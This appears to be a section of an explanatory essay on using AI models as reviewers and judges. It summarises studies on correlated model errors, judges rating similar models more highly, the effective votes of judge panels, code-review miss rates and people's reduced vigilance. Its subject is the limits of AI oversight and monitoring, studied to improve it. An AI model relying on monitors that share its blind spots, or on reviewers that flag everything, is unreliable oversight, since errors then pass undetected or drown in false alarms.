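This is a company's own study, and its published summary gives no confidence intervals or baseline, so a 22% drop could mean a fall from 90% of readers to 70%, or from 10% to 8%. An AI model classified the written answers. Judging by the reading times and speeds, the polished version also seems to have been at least 10% longer, so the extra length may have hidden the flaws as much as the smooth prose did. Still, random assignment makes the study better evidence than a survey, and the remedy takes almost no effort.

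### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes, and there is a lot of evidence that their mistakes overlap.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

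Some of these shared errors are actually correct answers that were marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer, and traced the agreement to flaws in the test. These flaws can't account for the whole pattern, but they mean the figures somewhat overstate how often models fail together.

A model that shares another's mistakes is likely to approve them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for one of Meta's Llama models.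 On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

Other researchers had reported that models favour their own answers. Much of that apparent favouritism now looks like unreliable judgement on hard questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases in which a model acting as judge had preferred its own wrong answer, and replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge often preferred the replacement too. On average, this effect accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, though some bias remained in several models. Using a different model as reviewer therefore won't help much if it is also unreliable on the same questions.

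### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes weaken a panel. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people.

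A standard formula from survey statistics converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail on the same items. Kohli found an *r* of 0.39. The table applies the formula to panels of different sizes, using both this value and a hypothetical one about half as high.

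| Number of judges | Effective votes if *r* = 0.39 | Effective votes if *r* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 | 5.0 |

At the measured correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model (71.8%), whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but independent judges would be expected to all miss fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9% of the time.

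By the same method, ten people were worth four to six votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison favours people because right answers were defined by a majority of human opinions. Kohli also notes that correlations may differ in tasks such as code review.

The correlation would also reduce the benefit of a second reviewer. Two independent reviewers who each catch 40% of faults together catch 64%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the chance that both miss a fault rises from 36% to about 45% (0.6² + 0.39 × 0.6 × 0.4), so together they catch about 55%.

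A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check labels for online shopping data. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it beat every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. A judge from a new family therefore added more than another from a family already on the panel.

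A panel's accuracy also depends on how it combines its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about one question in seven the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker outside model was no better than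 Opus 4.6. The study has a single author and used software to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors.

### What AI reviewers still add

Newer models miss many errors too. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All had passed the usual tests, but stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. The largest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong changes on its lowest effort setting and 45% on the highest one tested. No model accepted fewer than 45% on any setting.

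These were unusually hard cases, because ordinary testing had already removed the obvious failures. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, it is also debatable whether the original request required what the stricter test checked. The lead author's company makes an AI review tool, but the results are not favorable to such tools.

A reviewer that catches just over half of the faults missed by testing can still be worth having. The Opus 5.5 reviews cost an average of about nine US cents each. Across all three models and settings, the reviewers wrongly rejected the change in only 27 of 315 reviews of sound changes (9%).

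AI models can resemble one another closely and still catch errors that experts have missed. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested AI on 29 known errors in proofs or equations, taken from 26 mathematics and computer science papers that had been corrected or retracted. A single request to a model would have caught more than half of the errors, and Google's specialised tool nearly all. AI has also found flaws in OpenSSL and curl that people had overlooked for decades.

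The test on flawed papers measures only the catch rate, and a model can score well on that by objecting to everything. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three freely available models flagged most of the published articles they were given as containing "clear errors", and one flagged almost all of them. Spot checks showed that some of the reported errors were wrong and others were trivial. To reduce false alarms, *To Err Is Human* (2025) has GPT-5 list possible mistakes in a paper and then recheck each one.

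The benefit of an AI reviewer also depends on how carefully people check after it. Suppose a person working alone catches 60% of faults, but only 47% of those an AI has missed, the same proportional drop as in the circuit-board experiment. If the AI catches 60% of the faults, the two together catch 79%, compared with 84% if the person stayed as careful as when working alone. But if the AI catches only 10%, together they catch 52%, fewer than the person would alone. The AI has to catch about a quarter of the faults to make up for the lost attention. People might trust such a weak tool less and stay more alert, but only if they find out how much it misses.
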